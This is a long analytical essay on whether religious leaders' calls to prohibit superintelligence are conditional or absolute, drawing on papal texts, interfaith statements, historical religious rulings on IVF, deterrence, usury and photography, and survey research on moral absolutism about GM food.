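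The phrase "that nobody knows how to control" has no comma before it, so by the usual rules of English the signatories reject only the smarter-than-human machines that fit that description. If somebody learned to control one, their sentence would no longer apply to it. A missing comma in an open letter is weak evidence, but the rest of the letter supports the same reading. The signatories urge the president to speed up research that might produce smarter-than-human machines, and people who thought such machines wrong in themselves would hardly do that.

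They do give one objection that would remain even if superintelligence could be controlled. They write that nearly all religious traditions warn against a world "where work is no longer necessary", and a superintelligence that worked perfectly would bring that world closer than one that kept failing. They do not say whether this counts against building a superintelligence or only against letting it take everyone's job.

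In an interview in Business Report (2025), Moore also called it "very perilous" for a few individuals to claim "godlike powers" and make decisions for everyone else. His complaint is that a few people would decide for everybody, and a public vote would largely address it, although "godlike powers" sounds like an accusation that the builders are taking what belongs to God. In the same article, the late Pope Francis warns that people can abuse thinking machines through the old temptation "to become like God without God", which is also a warning about what users and makers do with the machines.

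This suggests that by "immoral" Moore mostly means reckless and high-handed. His third complaint, that superintelligence is "completely unnecessary", lowers how much risk is worth taking to build it, but does not make it wrong in itself either.

On the evidence so far, Moore is closer to Ruth than to Esther. But if he does think that building a safe superintelligence would be immoral, the Statement understates his view, and he is in the same position as Esther with her leaflets.

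Walter Kim, who leads the National Association of Evangelicals and also signed the Statement, objects in the release to racing towards superintelligence "without clear and morally informed parameters". As he words it, this objection would not apply to a slow project that had such parameters. In a July 2026 *Wall Street Journal* column, *A Christian Vision for the Future of AI*, he says that regulation can be "a guardrail, not a brake". This can be consistent with supporting a prohibition on superintelligence, because the column is about AI in general, and a person can want guardrails for most of it and a brake on one part.

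Kim's religious argument in the column could support a stronger conclusion than he draws. He explains that kings in the ancient Near East claimed to be the image of a god to justify their power. In Genesis, everyone has that royal dignity, including slaves. A believer could infer that nobody may set a new king over people who all have this dignity, and that a superintelligence beyond anyone's control would be such a king. Kim concludes only that religious people must help to shape AI "before it shapes us".

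### What the pope has said about superintelligence

Pope Leo's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, published in May 2026, has far more authority for Catholics than any of these joint texts, so people who want a ban have looked to it for support.

In paragraph 106 of his encyclical, Leo accepts that a slower pace of development may be right. He also writes that humanity must never be "replaced or surpassed", and a critic could try to base a permanent ban on that sentence. But he denies in paragraph 9 that technology is "inherently evil", and none of these passages forbids building a superintelligence or lists what engineers would have to prove first. The Associated Press (2026), in *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional*, summed up the encyclical as a call for robust regulation and for developers to serve the common good instead of profit.

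Paragraph 9 does not settle the question by itself, because someone can deny that technology as such is evil and still think that a particular technology is. A person who has nothing against metalwork may condemn thumbscrews, for example. A Catholic who thinks superintelligence is evil in itself therefore does not contradict the encyclical, but has to supply the argument for that view because Leo does not.

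A slower pace is also different from a halt. A government could follow paragraph 106 by making companies wait for each safety review before training a larger system, and superintelligence might still arrive several years later.

Leo has said similar things in speeches since then. In August 2026 he told a group of Catholic legislators that their task is "not to hinder innovation but to guide it wisely", according to a bulletin from the Holy See (2026). He asked for laws that encourage scientific creativity while protecting people from exploitation, as well as "robust legal frameworks" and independent oversight. A legislator could vote for a temporary prohibition on these grounds by arguing that the oversight does not exist yet, but a permanent prohibition would be harder to justify.

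On 30 October 2026 Leo spoke to AI researchers at the Vatican. The Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican's bioethics institute, had organised the meeting with the Future of Life Institute, which published the Statement. Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* lists two leading supporters of the Statement among the participants, Russell and Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute. The meeting was a good opportunity for Leo to endorse the prohibition if he wanted to.

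He did not take it. He thanked his listeners for their concerns and proposals and offered five considerations, none of which is a call to prohibit superintelligence. The first comes closest to the subject. In the Italian text of the speech, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita (30 ottobre 2026)*, Leo says that a reliable system that serves people is worth more than an extraordinarily powerful one whose consequences nobody can adequately foresee or control.

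This compares the value of two kinds of machine without forbidding the second kind. It criticizes the powerful machine because people could not foresee or control what it did, so evidence that they could would answer the criticism. Leo adds that people have a responsibility to guide AI, change it and, when necessary, refuse its applications. Refusing an application, such as a weapon, is different from refusing the technology, though a critic could argue that a superintelligence is so general that nobody can refuse its bad uses one at a time.

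The speech shows that Pope Leo did not think he had to mention the prohibition to that audience. He may have preferred to stay out of a dispute about legislation, or had other reasons for his silence.

Leo also disagrees with the evangelicals who wrote to President Trump, at least in emphasis. They wrote that there is "no alternative" to winning the AI race. He says that people who see AI merely as a race may look only at the finishing line and forget those they leave behind. His first point was that the future of AI is not predetermined. This matters to anyone who wants a ban of either kind, because a ban makes no sense if nobody can prevent what it forbids.

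He said his fifth consideration was the most urgent. People already know many of the ethical principles they need, he said, but lack the institutions, especially international ones, to put them into practice. He wants shared standards, independent oversight and clear ways of holding people accountable, so that others can examine and challenge decisions about how AI is developed and used. By this standard, a company's good test results would not be enough, because outsiders would also need the power to question the company.

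### Where these texts do say "never"

Religious leaders and their allies use "never" about AI mostly when discussing decisions and legal status. The roundtable declares that AI systems "must never be allowed to make life or death decisions", and mentions war, policing, border control, healthcare and the courts. This rule is permanent and unconditional, so a weapon that identified soldiers more accurately than any human could would still break it.

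The roundtable's rule seems broader than its drafters could have wanted. An implanted defibrillator decides whether to shock a patient's heart, because a patient who has collapsed cannot be asked. If a company improved the device with AI, the rule would apparently forbid it. Most members would surely make an exception, and would then need to explain which life-and-death decisions the rule covers.

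Benanti's version is narrower. He rules out "lethal decisions" by AI and says that taking a life or depriving someone of liberty must remain a human burden, because delegating such a decision strips the act of its moral weight. A defibrillator that acts to save its owner does not make a lethal decision in the ordinary sense, but a system that chose which patients should lose their ventilators probably would. Because his reason does not depend on the risk of mistakes, evidence that the system chose well would not answer it.

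Leo's wording is different again. His third consideration is headed "certain decisions must never be delegated", but he then requires that decisions affecting life, freedom and the use of force remain subject to "effective, informed and responsible human oversight". Someone can oversee a decision without making it. If software proposes targets and an officer has twenty seconds to approve each one, the officer has formally kept the decision, but the oversight is hardly informed. If instead a machine makes the choice and a well-informed officer watches and can stop it at any time, that might satisfy the oversight requirement while breaking the rule in the heading.

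The translations differ here as well. In the English text that Catholic Culture quotes, Leo worries about a person placed on a "target list", while the Italian refers to a list of suspects. A list of people to kill needs different safeguards from a list of people to investigate, and readers of the Italian would think the passage is more about policing than war.

Leo's position on weapons, at least, is clear. He encouraged the states due to meet in Geneva in November to take concrete steps towards a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. He recalled that Pope Francis had told G7 leaders in 2024 that nobody should ever entrust a machine with the choice to take a human life. Leo also ruled out lethal decisions by AI in chapter five of the encyclical. Repetition helps give a papal teaching weight, and two popes have now repeated this one in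 several settings. There is no comparable series of papal statements about superintelligence.

The other common "never" concerns rights. The roundtable, Benanti and Leo all reject legal personhood for AI. Leo's argument is partly practical, since he fears that personhood would obscure human responsibility and leave injured people facing "a faceless entity". He also quotes paragraph 99 of his encyclical, where he writes that these systems have no body or experience, feel no joy or pain, and do not know from within what love, work or friendship means. Better engineering might solve the practical problem, for example if the law also made a human answerable for everything the machine did, but it would not obviously give these systems what Leo says they lack.

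Another rule in the roundtable's appeal might count against even a safe superintelligence. Under the heading "No Human Devaluation", the members say, without attaching any condition, that the design and use of AI should not make humanity "redundant, disenfranchised, devalued or replaceable". A superintelligence outperforms everyone at most or all cognitive tasks, so many people would be redundant at work however safe it was. An opponent could therefore say that the appeal forbids such a machine permanently, even after scientists and the public have agreed to it.

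On that reading the appeal contradicts itself, because it sets conditions for something that another of its principles always forbids. Its members more likely meant that companies should design and use a superintelligence in a way that doesn't push people aside. But that still adds a third requirement for a lawful superintelligence to the two well-known ones.

### Statements that leave superintelligence alone

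Other religious texts on AI neither rule out building superintelligence permanently nor oppose it until some condition is met. The Protestant statement *Image and Artifact* is one example, although it denies much about machines. It distinguishes three meanings of "artificial intelligence": the systems people use now, an imagined general system that would match or exceed people in every field, and the philosophical claim that a machine could really have a mind. Most of its theological judgements are about the third, and it calls the second a "projection".

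An engineer who built a superintelligence and agreed that it had no mind would therefore not contradict any of the denials about souls and minds. Article XV comes closest to a condemnation. It denies that "the engineering of a singularity", a moment when AI improves so fast that human life changes beyond recognition, can bring immortality or perfection, and it calls such hopes a tower of Babel "raised in silicon". But the article condemns hoping for salvation from a singularity, not building one. The drafters also deny that a technology's benefits can justify whatever harm it does. They leave legislation to others, and their final article rejects both "uncritical embrace" and "wholesale withdrawal".

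Jewish and Muslim leaders have mostly made statements of this general kind when speaking jointly with Christians. The Rome Call for AI Ethics, which the Pontifical Academy for Life launched in 2020 with Microsoft and IBM, asks for transparency, inclusion, accountability, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. In January 2023 representatives of the Chief Rabbinate of Israel and of the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace, an Islamic organisation, signed it. The Call does not prohibit superintelligence. It is also not a ruling in Jewish or Islamic law, so it does not settle whether building such a machine is forbidden and, if so, whether it is forbidden in itself or for another reason.

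The multifaith group that Kim joined in Rome in October 2025 chose five principles: accuracy, transparency, privacy, security and the common good of human dignity. Kim calls them a moral vocabulary, and the group met again in Athens in May 2026, with more faith leaders, to work out how to apply them. A superintelligence could satisfy the first four, so only the last gives much support to a critic who thinks building one is wrong in itself.

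In a resolution adopted at their 2023 convention, Southern Baptists asked companies and governments to develop and regulate AI with care, but did not ask for a ban. Evangelical leaders came closer to an absolute prohibition in their 2019 statement, which denies that people should ever use technology to usurp the dominion God gave them, but that denial applies to what people hand over to a machine.

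### Whether any of them says "never" to superintelligence itself

None of these statements calls superintelligence wrong in itself. Their firmest "never" concerns lethal decisions, and even the statement most opposed to superintelligence gives conditions under which its opposition would end.

That is weaker evidence about what religious people believe than it may seem. These are mostly Christian texts, and a stricter denomination or a single congregation could well have gone further. Joint statements also tend to include conditions, because conditions let people with different reasons sign together. Thomas can sign a ban that lasts until scientists agree, but Ruth cannot sign a permanent one, so a drafter who wants both signatures will choose the conditional ban.

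The texts are not independent of one another either. The Future of Life Institute published the Statement, hosts the letter to President Trump and helped to organise the Vatican meeting in October. Moore signed both the letter and the Statement. Benanti signed the Statement, and much of his wording matches the Rome appeal. Several religious leaders ask for scientific consensus and public support partly because a few people wrote those words and the rest agreed to them.

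Individual believers have gone further than the documents. The Sikh theologian Hardev Singh Virk, for example, wrote that his scripture does not sanction machines that act as superhumans. But he speaks for himself, and his main reason was fear of what such machines would do.

| Text, and whom it commits | On building superintelligence | Reason given | What would lift the ban | "Never" applies to |
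|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Christianity in the Age of AI*, May 2025: its signatories | Rejects machines "nobody knows how to control"; asks for no legal ban | Lack of control | Knowing how to control them (implied) | Nothing |
| *Fraternity in the age of AI*, September 2025: the roundtable | Not allowed "until" two conditions hold | Lack of control | Scientific consensus on safety and control; public consent | Life-or-death decisions; legal personhood |
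| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025: its signatories | Prohibition "not lifted before" two conditions hold | None in the text; signatories mostly cite danger | Scientific consensus on safety and control; public buy-in | Nothing |
| Benanti, undated: himself | May not proceed without oversight | Lack of control; machines must not be masters | Verified consensus that it can be safe; public consent | Lethal decisions; rights for AI |
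| *Image and Artifact*, undated: those who affirm it | No ban | None | Not applicable | Worshipping machines or treating them as persons |
| *Magnifica Humanitas*, May 2026: Catholics, to varying degrees | A slower pace may be right; no stated ban | Human dignity and the common good | Not applicable | Lethal decisions; humanity being "replaced or surpassed" |
| Leo XIV, October 2026: Catholics, with less weight than an encyclical | Prefers reliable systems to powerful ones nobody can control; no stated ban | Unforeseeable and uncontrollable consequences | Not applicable | Delegating decisions on life, freedom and force |
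| Rome Call, 2020: its signatories, Jewish and Muslim bodies among them since 2023 | No ban | None | Not applicable | Nothing about superintelligence |

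## How earlier religious prohibitions responded to evidence

Most of the religious leaders who want a prohibition on superintelligence want it "until" certain conditions hold. Nobody can know yet whether they would stop supporting it once those conditions were met, but some earlier religious rulings on new technologies and practices are old enough to show what happened when the facts changed. This section looks at altering inherited genes, in vitro fertilisation (IVF), nuclear deterrence, lending at interest and photography.

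### Curing inherited disease and improving the species

*Dignitas Personae* (2008), a Vatican instruction on bioethics, objects to two uses of genetic engineering for different reasons.

Paragraph 26 concerns gene therapy on the germ line (sperm, eggs and the cells that produce them), which would pass the cure on to a patient's descendants. The office approves in principle of gene therapy on other cells, if the patient consents and the risks are proportionate to the disease. It rejects germ-line therapy because the risks are "considerable and as yet not fully controllable". It limits this prohibition to the present, saying that nobody may expose future children to these risks "in the present state of research" and that the therapy is illicit "in its current state".

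Paragraph 27 concerns enhancement, or altering genes to improve people who are not ill. Most of the office's objections are predictions about consequences. Enhancement would encourage a eugenic mentality and stigmatise people who lacked the favoured qualities, and nobody could say without being arbitrary which changes were improvements. The office also objects to domination, calling enhancement an "unjust domination of man over man". Its last objection is intrinsic, that enhancement reflects an ideology "in which man tries to take the place of his Creator", and better laboratory technique would not answer that. A geneticist who showed that nobody had suffered any stigma would therefore have answered only part of the paragraph.

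The "not yet" in paragraph 26 also leaves less room for change than the words "present state of research" suggest. Gene therapy on an embryo requires IVF, which the Church condemns for other reasons, so the office would reject the therapy even if it were perfectly safe. Evidence of safety could change the judgment only for a therapy that reached the sperm or egg cells without IVF.

In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. Other scientists condemned him, largely because of the risk to the girls, and a Chinese court sent him to prison. The Vatican has not declared the risks controllable, and few geneticists would have done so then. The case therefore shows the Vatican stating a condition, but not yet whether it would honour that condition if the risks became controllable.

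### The "simple case"

The first IVF baby was born in 1978. Nine years later the same office issued the instruction *Donum Vitae* (reproduced by the online library IntraText), which considered what it called the "simple case". In this case, a husband and wife use their own sperm and eggs, the doctors destroy no embryos, and the husband does not masturbate to provide the sperm. The office set aside every other wrong it associated with IVF to see whether IVF itself was still wrong, much as the safe-machine test does with superintelligence.

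The Vatican's doctrinal office judged IVF "in itself illicit", even when everything is done to avoid the death of embryos, because it separates the making of a child from the sexual union of the parents. It also said that nobody may subject a child's coming into the world to "standards of control and dominion".

Since 1978 IVF has produced more than ten million children, most of them healthy. In 2008 the Vatican's doctrinal office still called the technique "always intrinsically illicit". The children's health was not evidence against this objection, which never included a prediction that they would be ill.

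Experience did give the office further reasons to object. In 2008 it complained that freezing embryos requires IVF, kills many of them, deprives the rest of a mother's womb for a time, and leaves them open to further manipulation. Clinics have since adopted a faster freezing method that most embryos survive, which largely answers the complaint about deaths but not the other three. The office also wrote that thousands of abandoned embryos were in "a situation of injustice which in fact cannot be resolved", because it could find nothing acceptable to do with them.

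Other religious authorities reached a different verdict just as early. In 1980 the head of Egypt's fatwa office, who later led Al-Azhar, the centre of Sunni learning in Cairo, ruled that a married couple may use IVF with their own sperm and eggs, but not with a donor's. The oldest IVF child was then a toddler, so there was little evidence about how such children would grow up. Evidence of safety therefore explains neither the Catholic refusal nor the Muslim permission. The two authorities disagreed about what IVF was. The Muslim ruling treated it as a couple having a child within marriage with a doctor's help, while the Catholic one treated it as technicians making the child in the couple's place.

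### Deterrence, tolerated and then condemned

In 1982, the *Message of His Holiness Pope John Paul II to the General Assembly* told the United Nations that deterrence, or preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate, "may still be judged morally acceptable" in the conditions of the time, as a step towards disarmament and not as an end in itself. It called deterrence a minimum that nobody should be satisfied with, because of the "real danger of explosion". This permission would end if its conditions were no longer met. The Statement on Superintelligence also sets conditions, but for ending a prohibition.

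American bishops took the same view in 1983. Fifteen years later, 75 of them said in a statement, reproduced as CCNR's *75 U.S. Catholic Bishops*, that their acceptance of deterrence was "strictly conditioned" and that deterrence could only be an interim policy.

The Church became stricter about nuclear weapons even though no state used one in those years or in the two decades that followed, and the world's stockpile fell by more than three-quarters from its peak in the 1980s. In 2014 Archbishop Silvano Tomasi, speaking for the Vatican, said that relying on deterrence had "created a less secure world", according to the Arms Control Association's *Pope Francis Condemns Possession of Nuclear Weapons*. Three years later Francis (2017), in *Address of His Holiness Pope Francis to Participants in the International Symposium*, condemned the "very possession" of the weapons as well as the threat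 to use them.

Pope Francis's reasons for condemning nuclear weapons in 2017 were mostly about danger. He mentioned the catastrophic effects of any use, the spread of nuclear technology to new states, a "false sense of security", and the "mentality of fear" that the weapons served. The sentence that condemns possession begins "If we also take into account the risk of an accidental detonation", so the condemnation rests at least partly on that risk. At Hiroshima in 2019 he condemned possession without that condition. Possessing nuclear weapons "is immoral, as I already said two years ago", Francis (2019) said in *Meeting for Peace*. AsiaNews' *Pope in Japan* (2019) reports that he added the words about possession to his prepared text. A Catholic who knew only the Hiroshima speech would hear an unconditional prohibition and would not learn that the risk of accidents had been part of the reason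 for it.

Francis could take account of 72 years without a nuclear war and still think the risk was serious. If the chance of a nuclear war were 1 percent every year, the chance of getting through 72 years without one would be 0.99^72, or about 48 percent. At 10 percent a year, it would be about one in 2,000. The record is therefore strong evidence against a very high annual risk but weak evidence against a moderate one, which would still be alarming over a century or two.

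Francis also had some reason to think that John Paul's condition had failed. There were fewer warheads, but he said that the arms race "continues unabated", and no nuclear power seemed to be on its way to giving the weapons up. His 2017 address doesn't mention the 1982 judgement, which left others to explain how the two fit together. *Pope Leo criticizes nuclear deterrence on 80th anniversary of Hiroshima bombing* (2025), a Reuters report carried by Arab News, says that Francis changed the Church's teaching. A defender could say that Francis reversed nothing, since John Paul had accepted deterrence only in the conditions of his time.

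Leo has since added an objection to deterrence that doesn't depend on the risk of accidents. He wrote in *Message of the Holy Father Leo XIV for the 59th World Day of Peace* (2025) that deterrence rests on "fear and domination by force". A missile that could never go off by mistake would still dominate people in that way. Leo also accepts in general that new weapons can change what the Church teaches. On 25 November 2026 he said that the nature of modern wars had led the Second Vatican Council to "update the Church's teaching", according to ICN's *Pope appeals for an end to wars and the arms race*.

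### What counts as a loan

For centuries the Church condemned usury, which meant taking any profit from a loan, not just charging too much. Pope Benedict XIV wrote in *Vix pervenit* (1745) that a loan "by its very nature" requires the borrower to return only as much as he received. He rejected the excuses that the profit was small, that the borrower was rich, or that the borrower had used the money to make more. A lender could not defend himself by showing that his loan had hurt nobody, so the objection was to the act itself. Under the older, stricter rule, lenders could not charge for the risk they ran, and even hoping for interest was a sin called mental usury, as Noonan (1966) explains in *Authority, Usury and Contraception*.

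Yet in the same letter Benedict XIV accepted that reasons "not at all intrinsic to the contract" might entitle a lender to more than he had lent. Theologians call these extrinsic titles. According to *Usury Redux*, a summary of Noonan's history of usury, the main ones were losses the lender had incurred and profits he had given up.

Suppose a merchant lends a neighbour 100 coins for a year and gets back 105. If the extra five coins are the price of the loan, the merchant is a usurer. But if he took the 100 out of his cloth business, where they would have earned him five, the neighbour is only making up the merchant's loss.

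People with money could also avoid lending by buying annuities, taking land as security, dealing in bills of exchange or forming partnerships, as Econlib's *Capital and Interest* describes. A partner differs from a lender because he shares the losses of the business. The "triple contract" was more doubtful. An investor put 100 coins into a partnership that he hoped would earn 12. He gave up four of the 12 to insure his capital, then exchanged the remaining uncertain eight for a certain five. Each of the three agreements was lawful, but together they amounted to a loan at 5 percent. Pope Sixtus V condemned such arrangements in 1586, and theologians kept arguing about exactly what his condemnation covered.

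The economy changed until almost anyone with money could invest it at a profit, so almost every lender was giving up a profit by lending. Nobody had discovered in the meantime that loans were harmless. *Usury and Interest* (Advent, 2024) traces how later followers of Aquinas, among them Alphonsus Liguori, developed his theory until it allowed "a universal right to charge interest", given a proper intention. This is in tension with Benedict's warning to lenders, in his letter, not to persuade themselves rashly that they had another ground for charging interest. The later theologians could answer that he was writing when many people had nowhere to invest.

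According to *Usury Redux*, priests hearing confessions began to treat lenders differently in 1822. From about 1830 the Roman offices told them not to trouble penitents who charged interest at the legal rate and were willing to accept any later ruling from the pope. In *La question economique*, a book on lending, the French priest Morel admits that Catholics of his time behaved very differently from their ancestors. No pope ever announced that usury was innocent, and the rule against it survives, though hardly any ordinary loan breaks it.

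### Photographs as reflections

Reports of the Prophet Muhammad's sayings include a severe warning that on the day of judgement God will tell people who made images of living things to bring those images to life, and they will be unable to. Jurists have usually explained the prohibition by saying that the maker imitates God's act of creating and that people may end up worshipping the image.

Religious critics object to superintelligence both as wrong in itself and because of what it risks. Some of them accuse engineers of usurping God's power to make minds while denying that a machine can have one. The Islamic warning against image-making addresses this difficulty, because it does not excuse image-makers for failing to create life. God commands them to bring their images to life, and they are punished even though they cannot.

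After the camera was invented, Muslim jurists had to decide whether a photographer makes an image. Early in the twentieth century Muhammad Bakhit al-Muti'i, the grand mufti of Egypt, ruled that he does not. He reasoned that God has already made the person and the light that falls from him, and the photographer only captures a shadow or reflection, like keeping what appears in a mirror. The Saudi jurist Ibn Uthaymin later compared some kinds of photography to photocopying a letter, where the handwriting on the copy still belongs to the person who wrote the letter, not to whoever worked the machine.

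Both men kept the prohibition on making images but denied that it covered photographs. Neither argued that photographs were harmless, and Ibn Uthaymin thought a photograph could still be wrong because of its intended use.

Other scholars rejected the new description. The hadith scholar al-Albani thought the distinction between hand and machine absurd, since it would also excuse someone who pressed a button on a machine that made statues. Ibn Baz, a grand mufti of Saudi Arabia, kept the old description and continued to forbid photographs of living things, but he loosened the rule by allowing them where people needed them, for instance for identity documents. Digital cameras have since reopened the argument. The Pakistani jurist Taqi Usmani holds that a picture on a screen is not fixed to anything, so it resembles a reflection until somebody prints it.

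### Whether safety evidence moves the rules about risk

These cases fit fairly well with the idea that prohibitions of an act itself change only when people describe the act differently. The rules on usury and photography loosened in this way. Catholic teaching on IVF has not loosened, and the Vatican has not accepted a different description of what the couple and their doctors are doing. The cases seem to give less support to the idea that evidence of safety changes prohibitions based on risk.

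The first half has less support. None of the five cases shows an authority lifting a ban because the practice had turned out to be safe. No one has yet met the Vatican's condition for germ-line therapy, and the Church moved towards prohibiting deterrence.

Jewish law has a clearer example of a fact about danger lifting a prohibition. The rabbis of the Talmud forbade drinking water that someone had left uncovered, in case a snake had drunk from it and left venom behind. Medieval authorities in northern Europe allowed it because there were few snakes where they lived, and the *Shulchan Aruch*, the standard code of Jewish law, agrees. But even these authorities explained that no court had to repeal the rule, because the rabbis had only ever meant it for places with snakes. The rule against eating chicken with milk also began as a precaution, and no comparable reading has loosened it.

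So the line between the two kinds of change is not sharp. Authorities who respond to evidence of safety may also reinterpret the rule, and those who redescribe an act usually cite facts about it. The theologians relied on the fact that the economy was full of investments, and the mufti on the fact that the machine worked without drawing. These facts showed what kind of act it was, but were little evidence of whether it would hurt anyone.

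Sometimes a religious verdict changes because the practice itself has changed. The Vatican calls it gravely illicit to take stem cells from a living embryo, because doing so kills the embryo, but has no objection to taking them from an adult. Researchers who learned to turn ordinary adult cells into cells very like embryonic stem cells therefore did not break the rule. Other researchers proposed to make such cells from something meant to resemble an embryo without being one. In the Vatican's view, they first had to establish what it was, because the "mere probability" that a person is involved is enough to forbid killing it. Someone who thought a machine might be a person could apply the same reasoning to switching it off.

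### What five chosen cases cannot prove

These five cases were chosen because they are well documented and most show a change. Four are Catholic and one is Islamic. The Vatican publishes its decisions in numbered paragraphs, which makes changes easy to see, while a tradition without a central authority may change its position and leave little record. Five other prohibitions could show a different pattern.

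The cases also do not show what caused the changes. Merchants wanted credit and governments wanted passport photographs. Morel's remark about his contemporaries suggests that theologians may partly have been catching up with what Catholics already did. If a new description of a practice is accepted only where many people stand to gain from it, demand may have mattered more than the arguments. In that case, scholars may not judge superintelligence on its merits either, because the demand for it could be enormous.

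Religious authorities also had more time to revise earlier prohibitions. Medieval councils condemned usury about 700 years before confessors stopped asking about it, whereas some forecasters expect superintelligence within a few years. A jurist who wrongly permitted photography could withdraw his ruling, but a church that wrongly permitted a machine nobody could stop would gain little by doing the same.

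### How someone might redescribe superintelligence

A company that wanted religious approval could borrow the mufti's argument almost word for word. It could say that its system was trained on human writing, so the company had captured a reflection of human thought and had not made a mind. The Vatican has already called AI "a pale reflection of humanity", though it meant this as a criticism. The description suits a chatbot that repeats what people have said, but it suits a superintelligence badly, because a machine that outperforms everyone does something no photograph of them could.

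When Leo presented his encyclical, he said that AI, "like nuclear energy", must serve everyone, as Arms Control Association's *The Pope’s Historic Encyclical* (2026) reports. Popes have condemned nuclear bombs without condemning power stations, which depend on the same physics. Supporters of superintelligence could describe a machine under public control as the power station. But one general system might design both medicines and weapons on request, whereas a power station can't be turned into a bomb so easily. The supporters would need evidence of control to show that they could keep these uses apart.

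The triple contract suggests that religious authorities should be wary of descriptions that treat a combined system as separate parts. Suppose a tradition forbids any machine that outperforms humans at most cognitive tasks. A company builds ten systems, each superhuman at a different tenth of those tasks, and connects them. It can truthfully say that none of the ten breaks the rule, just as each of the investor's three agreements was lawful. Whether the company has built a superintelligence depends on whether we judge the systems separately or together.

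New descriptions can also make a rule stricter. Pope Francis extended his condemnation of nuclear weapons from using them to having them, and a critic could extend an objection to superintelligence in the same way. A company that keeps an uncontrollable system in its laboratory and never releases it would call this research, but the critic would say that the company already possesses something that threatens everybody, and that possessing it is enough to condemn the company.

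One way to test a new description of a practice is to ask what the rule still forbids once people accept the description. Bakhit's account of photography left the ban on statues in place, and someone who lends to a starving neighbour at a profit may still be a usurer. If engineers described superintelligence so that nothing a builder did could count as making a rival to God, believers would have good reason to suspect that accepting the description meant abandoning the rule.

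## Whether people who call a technology wrong in itself change their minds

Popes and muftis who change a ruling usually publish something that shows how they did it, but ordinary believers rarely do, so researchers have to ask them whether they have changed their minds. Most of the research concerns genetically modified (GM) food, which people have eaten and debated since the 1990s.

### "No matter how great the benefits"

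In the summer of 2013, Scott et al. (2016), in *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food*, asked Americans online whether they opposed genetically engineering plants and animals, and whether it should be "prohibited no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks". They called people who said yes to both questions absolute opponents.

The psychologists recruited 1,022 adults who matched the population in age, gender and income, and dropped those who failed attention checks. They also excluded 56 people who said they did not oppose genetic engineering but wanted it banned. Of the remaining 803, 64 percent opposed genetic engineering, and 71 percent of those opponents were absolute. They concluded that many opponents would not respond to arguments about risks and benefits.

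Other surveys have found similar attitudes in Europe. Inbar, Scott and Rozin (2025), in *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food*, surveyed 1,599 people and found that 81 percent of opponents in the United States, 87 percent in Germany and 93 percent in France wanted a ban whatever the consequences. Jauernig, Uhl and Waldhof (2023), in *Genetically Engineered Foods and Moral Absolutism*, surveyed 636 Germans and also asked supporters the reverse, for example whether GM crops should be allowed however great the risks. Opponents were more absolutist than supporters and less likely to judge actions by their outcomes.

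Someone who agrees with the survey's statement supports an absolute prohibition, but could do so for any reason. A respondent who thought that GM crops might destroy all life on earth could want them banned however small the risk, and would still be objecting to the danger.

### Whether they meant it

People can easily say they oppose something "no matter how great the benefits" without thinking of any benefits. When Scott et al. asked the same people about fishing that kills dolphins, 72 percent were absolute opponents of that too, though presumably some of them would allow it if a village were starving.

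*No Absolutism Here* (Gray and Schein, 2016) argues that people who oppose GM food absolutely do so mainly because they think it is harmful. Gray and Schein calculate that perceived harm explains 30 times as much of the variation in these people's moral judgements as disgust does, and they call the position "empty absolutism". The original researchers rejected this criticism, but in their data too, support for legal restrictions was much more closely associated with perceived risk than with disgust (standardised coefficients of 0.53 and 0.14).

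These figures do not show whether the dislike or the belief in danger came first. Scott et al. point out that people often judge a thing dangerous because they already dislike it. If a man believes that GM crops cause cancer because he thinks scientists have no business making them, he may just look for another danger when the cancer claim is disproved.

The most damaging criticism comes from *Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food "Morally Absolutist"?*, which reports five studies of the survey question itself. Most supposed absolutists misunderstood the question or could not give a valid answer to it. When the researchers clarified the question and screened out people who could not answer it validly, hardly any absolutists were left. In a test close to the safe-machine test, the researchers also helped opponents imagine a world in which GM food was safe and useful, and most said they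 would welcome it there.

Screening may also have removed some of the most determined opponents, if the researchers excluded people who could not or would not imagine safe GM food. Even so, it would be surprising if nearly half of Americans held a considered view that no benefit could justify a GM tomato.

Hurrying may also lead people to give absolute answers, and people often answer online surveys quickly. In an experiment by Goyal and colleagues, described in PsyPost's *Moral absolutism explains support for bans better than conservative or liberal ideology*, people under time pressure were more likely to agree with absolute moral statements.

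### What happened when researchers argued with them

*No, psychologists haven't shown that GMO opponents don't care about evidence* (2016) is right about the main survey, in which respondents predicted how they would react to risks and benefits but saw no evidence.

The same team did test the effect of arguments in a pilot study of 355 online workers. Some rated ten arguments for GM food, including that it could prevent blindness caused by vitamin A deficiency, before saying whether they were absolutely opposed to it. The others answered that question first. Absolute opponents made up 35 percent of those who answered before seeing the arguments and 29 percent of those who answered after. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the study was also small enough that it could easily have missed a real effect.

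For *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, Baron and Leshner (2000) ran seven small experiments, each with 46 to 63 people, mostly students, on values that people say they would never trade for anything else. In one experiment, participants said whether each of eight acts, such as causing the extinction of fish species, could be acceptable if the benefits were great enough. The researchers then asked some of them to imagine for themselves a benefit that would justify the act.

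Participants who reconsidered only half of the items answered "never" to 48 percent of that half before reconsidering and 34 percent after. On the other half, the figure went from 46 to 47 percent. Among all participants who reconsidered any items, 17 of 51 "never" answers changed. In another 16 cases, people thought of a benefit that would justify the act but still answered "never", perhaps out of stubbornness or because they believed the case they had imagined would not happen.

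In another of the experiments, 49 people imagined they were regulators deciding whether to approve a new kind of genetically engineered wheat. The wheat might, for example, halve child malnutrition in the poorest countries but kill one in every million people who ate it. Only 4 percent of their answers were that the wheat would be unacceptable even if it did no harm. Another 16 percent were that it would be acceptable if people could be certain it was harmless, but that they never could be certain. This second objection is based entirely on danger, like the demand that superintelligence carry no risk at all.

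Many who refused to accept any harm relented when the odds were good enough, and Baron and Leshner call such values "strong opinions, weakly held". When the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was one in ten million, they approved the wheat in 43 percent of cases, compared with fewer than 8 percent when the chance of harm was one in ten.

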